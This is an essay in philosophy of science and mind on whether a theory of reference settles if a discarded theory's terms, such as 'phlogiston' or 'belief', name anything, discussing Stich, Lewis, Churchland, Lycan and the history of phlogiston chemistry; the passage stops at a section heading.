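# Whether a theory of reference decides if a concept was eliminated

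## What happens to a theory's terms when the theory is replaced

When scientists replace a theory, they also decide whether the things it described exist. Many chemists of the eighteenth century explained burning by a substance they called phlogiston, and chemists now hold that no such substance ever existed. Ancient astronomers commonly took the stars to be eternal, unchanging lights, fixed to a single great sphere that turned around the Earth once a day. In fact, stars are balls of hot gas at very different distances from us, they form and burn out, and they appear to move across the sky each day because the Earth turns. Yet nobody denies that the ancients were talking about the stars, even though they were badly wrong about them. Astronomers now hold that the great sphere, which was part of the same theory, never existed.

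*Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing or things it picks out, as "Venus" picks out a planet. A predicate's *extension* is the set of all the things it is true of. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, the philosopher Stephen Stich gives the example of "is a sheep", whose extension includes every past, present and future sheep and nothing else. A *theoretical term* is one that a theory introduced or that owes its role to a theory, as "phlogiston" does. We *eliminate* a term when we conclude that nothing it named exists, so that its extension is empty, as chemists did with "phlogiston". We *retain* a term when we conclude that its object exists but the old theory misdescribed it, as astronomers did with "star". A theory of reference is a general account of what ties words to things, so it seems like the right tool for telling whether a term was eliminated or retained.

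According to phlogiston theory, every combustible body contains phlogiston, and burning releases it into the air. On this theory, charcoal leaves little ash because it is rich in phlogiston, and a candle under a glass jar goes out because the trapped air can absorb only so much phlogiston. The same chemists held that a metal consists of phlogiston and a powdery "calx". Heating the metal in air drives off the phlogiston and leaves the calx, and heating the calx with charcoal puts the phlogiston back and restores the metal. But the calx weighs more than the metal, although it has supposedly lost something. In the 1770s and 1780s, Antoine Lavoisier developed the theory that replaced this one. On his account, a burning body takes up oxygen from the air, and a calx is a compound of metal and oxygen, heavier than the metal by the weight of the oxygen. In *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change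 by Means of Frames*, Schurz and Votsis set out the two theories as systems of classification and still find substantial structural continuities between them.

### Why a false theory can still have real objects

When a theory is false, the things it describes may not exist, or they may exist but have different properties. The theory of phlogiston was false, but so was the ancient theory of the stars, and we still believe in stars. So the theory's falsehood alone doesn't explain why we gave up phlogiston. Stich points out that if a few mistakes were enough to show that a theory's objects don't exist, very probably nothing we now believe in would exist, since every theory we now accept very probably contains some false claims.

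Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, make the same point about whole theories. They say we have good reason to prefer a new theory if it predicts more accurately, explains a broader range of phenomena better, and fits at least as well with established theories in neighbouring fields. The old theory can be worse in all these respects even though the things it describes exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were very wrong about what the planets are and how they move, but it would be "something of a joke" to say that Copernicus and Galileo showed that Ptolemy's planets do not exist. In a footnote, Ramsey and colleagues concede that Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, two influential philosophers of science, had entertained similar ideas. They find the suggestion singularly implausible, but add that it is less clear what is wrong with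 the accounts of meaning and reference that lead to it.

They call a change of theory *ontologically conservative* if the new theory keeps the objects of the old one or reduces them to its own. An old object is reduced if it turns out to be something the new theory describes in other terms. Their examples are temperature, which turned out to be the mean kinetic energy of molecules, and sound, which turned out to be wave motion in a medium. A change that is not conservative is *ontologically radical*. The distinction is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* credits it to a 1974 article by Steven Savitt and illustrates it with light and demons. Physicists came to identify light with a form of electromagnetic radiation without ever saying that light did not exist. Modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome, by contrast, contain nothing that anyone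 could sensibly identify with a malevolent spirit.

The labels "conservative" and "radical" apply more naturally to single terms than to whole theories. When astronomers gave up the ancient theory of the heavens, the change was conservative about the stars, which they kept, and radical about the celestial sphere, which they dropped. When physicists gave up the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, they dropped caloric and kept temperature. So even with a complete account of how one theory replaced another, with every false claim marked, we would still have to decide which label fits each term.

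Ramsey and colleagues ask why chemists did not conclude that phlogiston is oxygen and that the earlier theory had been mistaken about some of its properties. They have no general answer, and write that nothing in the philosophy of science "even comes close to a plausible and fully general account" of when a change of theory supports elimination. They suggest looking in the new theory for anything with which one might identify the old theory's objects, or to which one might reduce them. If everything in the new theory seems "deeply and fundamentally different", as moving molecules seem deeply different from an elastic fluid, elimination is the plausible conclusion. They admit that the result is "bound to be a judgment call", since there is no easy measure of how deep a difference goes.

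That concession is larger than it may seem, because someone who follows the procedure knows where to look but must still settle the hard question of how much difference is too much. Competent people set the threshold in very different places. Feyerabend, and perhaps Kuhn, suspected a radical change even when the differences between theories were fairly small. The philosopher William Lycan was ready to give up large parts of our common-sense view of belief and still say that we had been talking about belief all along. Ramsey and colleagues reject both positions by appealing to two verdicts that they expect readers to share: that Ptolemy's planets exist and that phlogiston does not. They state no principle from which both verdicts follow.

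Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, partly explains why some terms keep their referents through a large change of theory. A term can do so if there is no better candidate nearby, but if the candidates are close together, a slight change may shift the term from one to the next. This helps explain why "star" kept its referent, since nothing else in the sky is a good candidate for the name. But chemists say that "phlogiston" refers to nothing, which is a different outcome from shifting to a neighbouring object.

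### Belief as a term of a theory

People can be sure about planets and demons without a rule, but the lack of one matters where they disagree. Philosophers of mind were drawn into the theory of reference by a disagreement about belief. They use *folk psychology* to mean the everyday account of behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and similar states, viewed as a theory. It would include, for example, the generalisation that a person who wants something, and believes that a certain action is the best way to get it, will tend to perform that action unless something interferes.

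Most people do not think of themselves as using a theory when they say what they believe. *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft 1994) traces the idea that they do use one partly to a story Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956. Sellars imagined ancestors whose language described only public objects and their public properties. A genius among them, called Jones, notices that people behave intelligently even when they are not speaking, and explains this by supposing that inner episodes resembling speech occur in them. He teaches the others to apply the theory to their neighbours and then to themselves, until they can report their own thoughts without first observing their own behaviour. Sellars told the story not as history but to show that people could talk about their thoughts exactly as we do, with the same feeling of direct access, while using the terms of a theory that might be mistaken.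 Some philosophers reject the comparison because they think everyday talk of belief is partly normative, or serves mainly to warn, promise and congratulate. If they are right that such talk involves no theory, the argument against belief lacks its first premise, since there is no theory that could be false.

*Eliminativism* here is the claim that beliefs and desires do not exist. If it is true, then it is false that Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery, and also false that he signed it because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy, since there are no wants or thoughts. Stich and Ravenscroft find four claims in the writings of eliminativists: that "belief" and "desire" are terms of a folk theory (folk psychology), that the theory is seriously mistaken, that a mature science of the mind will not mention such states, and that the states do not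 exist. They call the relations among these claims murky. Authors on both sides of the debate sometimes seem to infer directly from the falsity of folk psychology that the states do not exist. At other times they seem to infer this from the claim that a mature science will not mention them, though explicit arguments for that inference are hard to find.

Some earlier writers had not separated elimination from retention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they moved between saying that there are only brain states and no mental states, and saying that there are mental states, which are brain states. W. V. O. Quine saw the ambiguity in 1960 but made light of it. He asked whether a physicalist who speaks only of bodily states repudiates pain or identifies it with a bodily state, and suggested that the distinction was unreal. Lycan and George Pappas replied in 1972 that one cannot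 have it both ways, because the everyday terms pick out either nothing or something physical. Savitt's distinction, two years later, made the two claims clearly different but did not by itself provide a way to choose between them.

### How Stich's position changed

Stich has argued for several positions on this question at different times. In 1983 he published *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, subtitled *The Case Against Belief*. In a later response to the philosopher Frances Egan (Stich, in *Replies to Critics*), he says he argued in the book that everyday attributions of belief are vague and vary with the context and the person making them, so a science of behaviour has no use for them. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, list the book among works that adopt a description theory of reference, on which a term in a theory refers to whatever satisfies all or enough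 of the theory's claims about it. On such a theory, if folk psychology is false enough, "belief" refers to nothing.

Lycan objected in 1988 that the conclusion that a concept has been eliminated depends on the choice of a theory of reference. He leaned towards a causal-historical theory, on which a term refers, through a chain of uses, to whatever it was first attached to, even if most beliefs about that thing are false. Ramsey and colleagues answered in a footnote that on so liberal a view it is hard to see why phlogiston should not turn out to exist, as oxygen. Folk psychology, the common-sense account of the mind, treats beliefs and desires as separate states, any of which may or may not be at work on a given occasion. For example, Alice may want both to talk to her assistant and to send some e-mail, and go to her office only because of the first desire, though the second could also have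 led her there. Ramsey and colleagues could find no such separate states in certain connectionist models, which are networks of simple units that store each item of information across many shared connections. They concluded that if those models are the best account of human memory, the change from folk psychology will be radical, but they took no position on whether the models are correct.

A year later, in 1991, Stich called the reply to Lycan a mistake. The reply had assumed that the correct theory of reference lies somewhere between the demanding theory and the liberal one. He now held that no theory of reference is correct for the terms of seriously mistaken theories. If so, and if folk psychology is as bad as eliminativists say, their thesis would very likely be neither true nor false.

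That argument still assumed that what exists depends on what our terms refer to, an assumption Stich later gave up. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he asked what a theory of reference is supposed to describe. He could find two answers, and argued that on either answer, such a theory would not help show whether beliefs exist. He had also moderated his view of the science, writing that the jury was "still out" on whether psychologists could build a successful theory with categories such as belief. Two years later, Bishop and Stich made a simpler objection. An argument that begins with a theory of reference needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about existence, and neither Lycan nor his opponents had defended one. *Against Arguments from Reference* (2009), which Stich wrote with Mallon, Machery and others, added evidence that people differ in the intuitions on which philosophers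 base their theories of reference, and argued that such arguments would fail even if someone supplied the missing premise. In replies to his critics published the same year, Stich no longer thought that the truth of eliminativism, or of any other claim about what exists, has any interesting link to the search for the correct theory of reference.

The 1991 and 2009 positions both deny that a theory of reference will settle whether something exists, but they have different consequences. If existence depends on reference and reference is unsettled, there may be no fact about whether beliefs exist. If existence does not depend on reference, an unsettled theory of reference does not affect that fact, if there is one. Does a theory of reference decide whether the objects of a discarded theory exist? If not, does something else decide it, or is it a choice? The answer now matters little for phlogiston.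 It matters more for belief, and for an artificial agent in an *ontological crisis*, whose designers stated its goals in terms of a picture of the world that the agent has since replaced.

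## Description theories and the case against belief

A description theory of reference helps eliminativists, who argue that beliefs do not exist, because it implies that the terms of a sufficiently false theory refer to nothing. But the philosopher David Lewis, who developed a precise version of it, used it to defend the view that mental states exist and are brain states. Whether his method favours him or the eliminativists depends on how much of folk psychology is false and how false a theory can be before its terms stop referring.

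### How a theory can define its own terms

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a detective who reconstructs a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. His listeners have never heard these names and he doesn't explain them, but they understand them because each name stands for whoever played a certain part in the story. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

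Lewis (1970) had already set out the general procedure in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. It starts by dividing the vocabulary into the new terms the theory introduces and the old terms people understood beforehand. The old terms need not describe anything observable.

In an invented example, some villagers find that their well water has turned bitter, and they blame something they call "murk". They claim that murk enters the wells when it rains and that it kills fish.

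1. Write the theory as one sentence: "Murk enters the wells when it rains, and murk kills fish." With R for "enters the wells when it rains" and K for "kills fish", this is R(murk) ∧ K(murk).
2. Put a variable in place of the new term: R(x) ∧ K(x). Anything that makes this formula true *realises* the theory. A theory with three new terms needs three variables, and then three things realise it together, as Plum, Peacock and Mustard do.
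3. State that exactly one thing realises the theory: ∃!x (R(x) ∧ K(x)). The weaker statement that at least one thing does so is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had observed that it has all the consequences of the original theory that one can express in the old vocabulary.
4. Define the new term as a name for that one thing: murk = the x such that R(x) ∧ K(x).

Suppose a chemist now finds that copper salts from an old mine wash into the wells when it rains and kill fish, and that nothing else does both. Then murk is copper salts. On Lewis's account, this identification follows from the definition of murk and the chemist's finding. Many philosophers had thought instead that scientists choose to adopt such identifications because they make the total theory simpler. Lewis expected identifications of mental states to follow in the same way. If a mental state is by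 definition whatever occupies a certain causal role, and physiologists find that a certain neural state occupies it, then the mental state is that neural state.

If nothing both enters the wells with the rain and kills fish, "murk" refers to nothing. Lewis says the same of "phlogiston", since phlogiston theory "comes nowhere near being realized". Hilary Putnam had objected that such an account would make the terms of refuted theories meaningless. Lewis answered that they would be like "the moon of Venus", which names nothing, although we know what it would name if Venus had a moon. He also holds that a theory's terms name nothing if the theory has two realisations. If copper salts and lead salts both fit the description of murk, then "murk" is like "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons.

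Taken strictly, the method makes too many terms empty. If the detective says Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, his story is true of no one, but his listeners would hardly conclude that "Y" names nobody. Lewis therefore lets the terms name whatever comes nearest to realising the theory, provided there is only one nearest candidate and it is near enough.

### From a false folk psychology to an empty word

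To apply the method to the mind, Lewis would collect the platitudes of folk psychology, which are the generalisations about perception, mental states and behaviour that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Since a few may be wrong, his defining sentence requires only that most of them be true. With only three platitudes, A, B and C, it would be (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C). One theory defines all the mental terms at once, so if too few of the platitudes are true, "belief", "desire" and "pain" all name nothing.

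Lewis did not think that anyone had ever introduced mental terms as parts of a theory. He calls Sellars's story of Jones, the genius who invented talk of inner episodes, a myth, but suggests that it is a good myth if our mental terms mean just what they would mean had the story been true. He offers this as an untested working hypothesis. His one piece of evidence is that the platitudes strike many philosophers as close to true by definition, as they would if they defined the mental terms.

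Bishop and Stich set out the eliminativist's argument in steps. Up to its conclusion about reference, it runs as follows.

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and "belief" is one of its central theoretical terms.
2. Folk psychology is false and radically misleading about the causes of behaviour.
3. A theoretical term refers to the things that have all or most of the properties the theory ascribes to them, so the central terms of a radically false theory refer to nothing.
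4. Therefore "belief" refers to nothing.

Concluding from this that there are no beliefs requires a further premise about reference and existence. Lycan, who rejects the description theory in the third step, finds any such philosophical premise less credible than the everyday fact that Granny wants a beer.

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, supports the claim that folk psychology is a theory by comparing its generalisations with the laws of physics. A physicist can state that, for any numbers m and f, a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. In the same way, anyone can state that, for any proposition p, a person who hopes that p and discovers that p is pleased that p. Churchland also holds that the laws in which a theoretical term occurs fix its meaning, so his view is close to a description theory.

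Churchland's case that folk psychology may be false begins with what it cannot explain. Nobody can use beliefs and desires to explain mental illness, sleep, creative imagination or how a fielder runs to where a ball will land. Learning is particularly hard to explain this way, because babies and animals learn without language, and the ability to form and handle beliefs must itself be learned. Churchland adds that people today are hardly better than Sophocles at explaining behaviour in these terms, and that they apply the terms to much less than they once did, since they no longer think the wind is angry or the moon jealous. He thinks the worst problem is folk psychology's isolation from the rest of science. Physicists, chemists, biologists and neuroscientists have built a single, coherent account of human beings, and he sees no prospect of reducing belief and desire to anything in it.

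Churchland concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination. That caution matters more when his evidence is used to support an argument about reference. On Lewis's method, a term loses its referent when too many of the theory's claims are false. Folk psychology's failure to explain sleep doesn't make any platitude about belief false. Its lack of progress since Sophocles is a reason to suspect the theory, but not an example of an error in it. Its isolation from other sciences bears more directly on reference, because the theory would have no realisation if nothing in a completed neuroscience occupied the role of belief. But Churchland could only predict that outcome, and he allowed that a successful reduction was still possible.

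### Clouseau's two beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues tried to identify a particular claim that might be false. They use the name *propositional modularity* for the everyday view that beliefs are separate states, each with a definite content. On this view, each belief may or may not be at work on a given occasion, and it helps to cause further beliefs and, eventually, behaviour.

In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, Inspector Clouseau is investigating a crime. He believes that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and to have come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. As Stich explains, Clouseau seems to have drawn this conclusion from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. But Ramsey and colleagues argued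 that if his memory is the kind of connectionist network they had in mind, which stores all his beliefs across the same connections, there is no way of saying which belief led him to the conclusion, and propositional modularity is false.

A philosopher who thinks that any organism has beliefs if it behaves in the right way can ignore all this, because on that view no discovery about memory could show that people lack beliefs. Stich reports a less sweeping reply from Andy Clark, who agreed that individual beliefs must be able to cause particular actions but denied that each one must be a separate state of the network. Clark proposed testing whether a belief caused an action by asking whether the person would have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there was a crash, but she would have dialled without believing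 that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash was a cause and the belief about cats was not, however the network stores them.

Stich replied with a version of the Clouseau example in which only the belief about the train was active. If Clouseau had lacked that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The belief about the train would then fail Clark's test for being a cause, though by hypothesis it was the cause. He added that such cases are common, since people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

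This is a good objection to the simple test. Clark could refine the test by asking whether Clouseau would have reached the conclusion in the same way and at the same moment, but he would then have to say what counts as "the same way" in a network with no separate beliefs. Even if Stich is right, the argument would directly show only that one cluster of assumptions about belief is false, and only if the connectionist models are right. It would not challenge the platitude that a person sitting at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. Whether "belief" then refers to nothing depends on how many of the claims associated with the term can be false while it still refers.

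### How many claims must be true

If a description theory tolerates no error, every term of an imperfect theory is empty, a result Stich warned of and called "pan-eliminativism". Eliminativism about belief would then be true but uninteresting, because nobody ever supposed that common sense was right about everything. A usable description theory must therefore tolerate some error, and Lewis's version does so by requiring only that most of the platitudes be true. Its defenders must then say how many platitudes count as "most" and whether they all carry equal weight.

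In another invented example, neuroscientists find that the nearest thing in the brain to a belief is a pattern spread across a whole network. The pattern fits the first three claims below but not the last two. Two philosophers, Anna and Ben, agree about the brain but weight the claims differently, according to how central they think each one is to being a belief.

| Claim | Does the pattern fit it? | Anna's weight | Ben's weight |
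|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires together cause action | Yes | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| People usually come to believe what they plainly see | Yes | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| People usually draw the obvious conclusions from their beliefs | Yes | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Each belief is a separate state, active or inactive on a given occasion | No | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| People can always tell what they believe | No | 0.15 | 0.15 |
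| **Total weight of the claims it fits** | | **0.65** | **0.45** |

With Anna's weights, "belief" refers to the pattern at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6, but to nothing at 0.7 or 0.8. With Ben's weights, it refers to nothing even at 0.5. More brain research would not resolve their disagreement, since they already accept the same findings.

Equal weights would not help, because the result would depend on how one divides the theory into claims. If three of five claims are true, the result is 0.60. If Anna splits the true claim about seeing into one about colours and one about shapes, four of six are true, and the result is about 0.67. If Ben instead splits the false claim about separate states into one about reasoning and one about action, three of six are true, and the result is 0.50.

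There is also no set way to count the platitudes. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that people will assent to an almost endless supply of generalisations. One example is that someone who believes that all scorpions are poisonous, and comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous. Anyone who counts each of these separately will get an enormous number of truths. A theorist could replace them with a few abstract principles, but Stich and Ravenscroft warn that there may be several equally simple ways to do so, perhaps using concepts that ordinary people have never heard of. The eliminativist would then have "no determinate target", and there would be no single list of claims from which to work out the proportion that are false.

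### Whether "near enough" removes the arbitrariness

Lewis's requirement that the referent be the *nearest* candidate can rule out a referent even without a threshold for how near it must be. Suppose copper salts enter the wells with the rain but do not harm fish, while lead salts kill fish but come from the pipes. If the two claims matter equally, the salts tie and "murk" names nothing. But comparing candidates does not settle the case of belief, where there may be only one serious candidate and the dispute is over whether it is good enough.

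The requirement that it be *near enough* is the same threshold again. Lewis admits that near-realisation is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand", which is fair when a detective gets a time wrong by twenty minutes. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* he suggests replacing the original theory with a slightly weaker one, which a thing realises exactly when it nearly realises the original. But whoever writes the weaker theory must already have decided which things count as near. Anna can write one that keeps the first three claims in the table, so that "belief" refers. Ben can write one that also keeps the claim about separate states, so that "belief" doesn't refer.

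If defenders could weaken a theory as much as they liked, they could save almost any theory. Churchland imagines a late defender of alchemy, whose predecessors held that a spirit called mercury makes metals shiny and easy to melt. The defender explains that being "ensouled by mercury" just means reflecting light, melting when hot and so on. Metals do all this, so the defender concludes that alchemy was basically right. Churchland says that one could rescue phlogiston in the same way, and he accuses philosophers who define mental states by their causal roles of doing this for belief. Lewis can reply that the spirit was so important to the alchemists' theory that nothing without it counts as a near-realisation. But he then needs a way to tell a theory's important claims from the rest.

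Lewis considers the possibility that some platitudes are indispensable, so that nothing that violates them even nearly realises folk psychology. His example is that nobody believes she is in pain unless she is, though he neither endorses nor rejects the idea that this platitude is indispensable. If the claim about separate beliefs were indispensable, Clouseau's case would be enough to leave "belief" without a referent, provided that the connectionists are right about memory. If the claim is an ordinary platitude, the same discovery would do little to show that "belief" lacks a referent. Lewis gives no procedure for deciding which it is.

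The verdict also depends on which version of a theory defines its terms after scientists revise it. If the current version does, psychologists could correct folk psychology one claim at a time and "belief" would still refer, so long as something realised each new version. If the original version does, enough corrections could leave "belief" referring to nothing. Lewis thought either answer could be defended, though each had drawbacks. He hoped the truth lay in between, but did not know what an intermediate position would look like.

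A vague threshold still leaves clear cases. Some people are certainly tall, even though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Similarly, phlogiston falls below any reasonable threshold, while the detective's conspirators meet it. An eliminativist who could show that folk psychology is as wrong as alchemy would not have to specify the threshold. Churchland predicts that folk psychology will prove about as wrong as that, but his evidence is largely that it leaves things unexplained. Ramsey and colleagues add one cluster of errors that depends on an unconfirmed model of memory. This evidence is too limited to put belief in the same class as phlogiston.

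Lewis at least offers a way to find out whether the unclear cases have an answer. He proposes it for theories with two realisations, which he calls false and Carnap would call true. Lewis says his account of a theory's terms is a hypothesis about the conventions of our language, so one could test it by seeing what the theory's audience would say on learning that it had two realisations. If they could not decide, his definition and Carnap's would be rival proposals within the "free choice left open by our conventions". One could ask people the same kind of question about a folk psychology with two in five of its claims false. If they could not say whether beliefs had turned out not to exist or only to be different from what they had thought, then by Lewis's standard the threshold would be open to choice.

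## Causal and mixed theories and the case of phlogiston

A causal-historical theory of reference does not make reference depend on a theory's claims being true, so it needs no threshold for how many must be true. Description theories dominated until the early 1970s. Raatikainen recounts in *Indeterminacy and reference* that Saul Kripke, Keith Donnellan and Hilary Putnam then attacked them, and that Kripke sketched the causal-historical alternative.

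### From a first use to a chain of speakers

Kripke's theory is easiest to see with proper names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name and pass it on, and a stranger centuries later can use it for the same person while knowing almost nothing about him. Stich gives the example of Jonah. Suppose the biblical story grew out of increasingly exaggerated tales about a real man who led a duller life, while another man of the period really did survive three days inside a great fish. On a description theory, "Jonah" names the man who was in the fish, because the story is true of him. On the causal-historical theory, it names the man the tales were about, because the chain of speakers leads back to him. Philosophers who argue for the causal-historical theory appeal to the intuition that this second answer is correct.

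Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, divides the theory into two parts. In *grounding*, a speaker who perceives a thing deliberately attaches a term to it. The philosopher Michael Devitt adds that later speakers may ground the same term again. In *borrowing*, other people pick up the term from someone who already has it. They don't need to be given a true description or remember where they got the term.

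Kripke and Putnam extended the theory to natural kind terms, such as "water", "gold" and "tiger". A speaker grounds "water" in a sample, and the word then applies to everything with the same underlying nature, whether or not anyone knows what that nature is. Kripke imagined discovering that cats were demons that a magician had planted among us. He was inclined to say that cats would then have turned out not to be animals, rather than that there were no cats. Reinikainen quotes Richard Miller's historical example of medieval European scientists, who were very wrong about the nature of magnets but were surely talking about magnets.

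Lavoisier's oxygen is a similar case. As Chang explains in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Lavoisier thought oxygen was the essence of acidity and gave it a name that means "acid-generator". He also thought the heat of a fire was a fluid, caloric, that came out of the oxygen gas. He was wrong on both points. Muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, contains no oxygen, and gunpowder burns without oxygen gas. A description theorist who gave these two claims enough weight would have to conclude that Lavoisier's "oxygen" referred to nothing. A causal theorist can say that it referred to oxygen, because Lavoisier had collected the gas and could attach the name to it.

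### Lycan's argument that "belief" refers

Lycan applied the theory to folk psychology in 1988. In a passage that Bishop and Stich quote, he compares "belief" with Putnam's examples and writes that it "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". He expected psychologists to find that the kind is some inner state that carries information, perhaps with only a few of the properties that common sense ascribes to beliefs.

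1. Our uses of "belief" lead back, through a chain of speakers, to certain inner states.
2. Those states belong to a single kind, whose nature psychologists can discover.
3. A term refers to the kind in which speakers grounded it, even if most of what they think about that kind is false.
4. Therefore "belief" refers to that kind, and beliefs exist, however bad a theory folk psychology is.

If this is right, the connectionists' findings about Clouseau's memory would not show that beliefs don't exist. Lycan could accept that Clouseau has no separate state for his belief about the train, and say that people had been wrong about how the brain stores beliefs.

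But a theory of reference supplies only the third step. Nobody knows of an occasion when someone first attached "belief" to an inner state. Speakers can point to a neighbour's behaviour but not to the state that causes it, and it is unclear whether noticing one's own thoughts is enough like pointing to a sample. The second step is a prediction about psychology, and similar predictions have failed elsewhere. For example, people long used "jade" for stones that turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If the behaviour we explain by belief comes from several unrelated kinds of state, Lycan would have to say whether "belief" refers to all of them, to one or to none, and he could not settle that from the causal chain alone.

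### Is phlogiston oxygen?

If people can be wrong about almost everything and still refer, it is hard to see how any discovery could show that a theory's objects do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues raise this worry when they object that, on Lycan's view, phlogiston might turn out to exist and to be oxygen.

Phlogiston was supposed to leave a burning body, whereas oxygen enters it. Lycan cannot rely on this difference alone to deny that "phlogiston" referred to oxygen, since on his view the chemists could have been wrong about the direction too. The materials in which they thought they had found phlogiston give him a better argument. They took charcoal, sulphur, phosphorus and metals to be rich in it, and these contain little or no oxygen, whereas a calx, which they thought lacked phlogiston, is full of oxygen. So if they attached the word to anything that charcoal and metals share, it was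 not oxygen.

The phrase "dephlogisticated air" makes the mismatch especially clear. Joseph Priestley, a leading phlogiston chemist, used it for oxygen, in which things burn unusually well, because he thought the gas was air without phlogiston. If "phlogiston" had meant oxygen, "dephlogisticated air" would have meant air without oxygen, and Priestley would have been using it for oxygen itself.

Ramsey and colleagues could drop the example of oxygen and keep their objection. Something made the charcoal burn in front of the chemists who used the word "phlogiston", and on a purely causal theory it seems that the word should refer to that, whatever it was. A defender of the causal theory may answer that chemists introduced "phlogiston" for a hypothetical cause, not for a sample they could point to. This is an important difference from "water", but it does not by itself make the word empty. Urbain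 Le Verrier, for example, inferred the existence of an unseen planet from the orbit of Uranus. He could have named the planet before anyone observed it, and the name would have referred to Neptune, which Johann Galle found in 1846.

Le Verrier later proposed another planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. There was no such planet. Physicists now use general relativity to explain the irregularity by the curvature of spacetime near the Sun. But nobody concludes that Vulcan exists and is a curvature of spacetime, because "Vulcan" was supposed to name a planet and the actual cause is nothing like one. If "phlogiston" is empty for the same reason, a description must have helped to fix its reference.

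The history also makes it harder to treat phlogiston as purely hypothetical. In *The ‘Instrumental’ Reality of Phlogiston*, Kim (2008) argues that for eighteenth-century French chemists it was as real as any other chemical substance. They obtained it through laboratory operations and included it in their tables of affinity, which showed how readily substances combine. Some chemists thought they had collected it. When a metal dissolved in acid, it lost its metallic properties and gave off "inflammable air", now called hydrogen. In 1766 Henry Cavendish held that this gas was pure phlogiston. Priestley reasoned that it should then turn a calx back into a metal, and he showed that it did. On a causal theory that counts Cavendish's gas as a sample of phlogiston, "phlogiston" would refer to hydrogen.

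### Other candidates for phlogiston

A more promising idea is to identify phlogiston with the absence of oxygen. Many of the old descriptions, such as how a calx turns back into a metal, become true if "gains phlogiston" means "loses oxygen". This reading also accounts for the changes in weight. According to Kitcher, whom Chang follows here, phlogiston chemists reasonably accepted Lavoisier's evidence that a burning body absorbs something from the air, and tried to combine it with their view that the body also gives off phlogiston.

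Cavendish had a precise version of this combination by 1784. He said that adding dephlogisticated air to a body came to the same thing as removing its phlogiston and adding water, which made it very hard to decide between the two theories by experiment. His rule can be written as an equation:

oxygen = water − phlogiston, and so phlogiston = water − oxygen.

Since water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, the rule implies that phlogiston is hydrogen. But a metal contains no hydrogen to lose. Cavendish could therefore predict a reaction's products even though the metal did not contain the substance his rule described.

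Some reactions also don't fit the reading of "phlogiston" as the absence of oxygen. In 1774 Carl Wilhelm Scheele made chlorine from muriatic acid and called it "dephlogisticated muriatic acid", because he thought the acid had lost phlogiston. Lavoisier's followers called it "oxygenated muriatic acid". Chlorine contains no oxygen, so what Scheele described as a loss of phlogiston was not a gain of oxygen.

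But it was a loss of electrons. Chemists now say that a substance is *oxidised* when it loses electrons and *reduced* when it gains them, whether or not oxygen takes part. In *Rekindling Phlogiston*, Allchin supports those who think the old chemists had roughly identified reducing potential, the capacity to reduce other substances, or perhaps available electrons. He counts Chang among them. In 1864 the chemist Alexander Crum Brown had no doubt that phlogiston was what his contemporaries called potential energy.

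Allchin used the concept of phlogiston to teach high-school students about metals. In one demonstration, aluminium turned iron ore into molten iron, and the class learned to describe this as a transfer of phlogiston from the aluminium to the ore, the same direction in which electrons move. Phlogiston chemists had also credited phlogiston with making metals shiny, malleable and conductive, properties that physicists now explain by the mobile electrons in a metal.

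Priestley's names for gases fit less well. According to *Elements and Atoms*, he called nitric oxide "nitrous air" and nitrous oxide "dephlogisticated nitrous air". By the usual way of counting, nitrogen has a larger share of the electrons in nitrous oxide than in nitric oxide. So nitrogen had gained electrons in the gas that had supposedly lost phlogiston.

A further difficulty is that electrons in a fire end up closer to the oxygen atoms in the products, rather than escaping into the air as a separate substance. Ash and calxes, which the chemists took to be poor in phlogiston, are also full of electrons. One could identify phlogiston with only the *available* electrons, but then it would no longer be a distinct material that a body contains and gives off.

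Even those who want a modern counterpart for phlogiston disagree about which to choose. Habashi (2006), in *Polemic history phlogiston theory electron chem equation gibbs energy*, argues for the electron against an earlier proposal that phlogiston was the Gibbs chemical potential of a material with respect to its oxide. An electron is a particle, whereas a chemical potential measures how energy changes as the amount of a substance changes. The usual verdict that "phlogiston" refers to nothing is easy to defend if phlogiston had to be a substance that burning bodies release. If it only had to be whatever lets a fuel burn and a metal reduce a calx, reducing power is a serious candidate.

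### The qua problem and mixed theories

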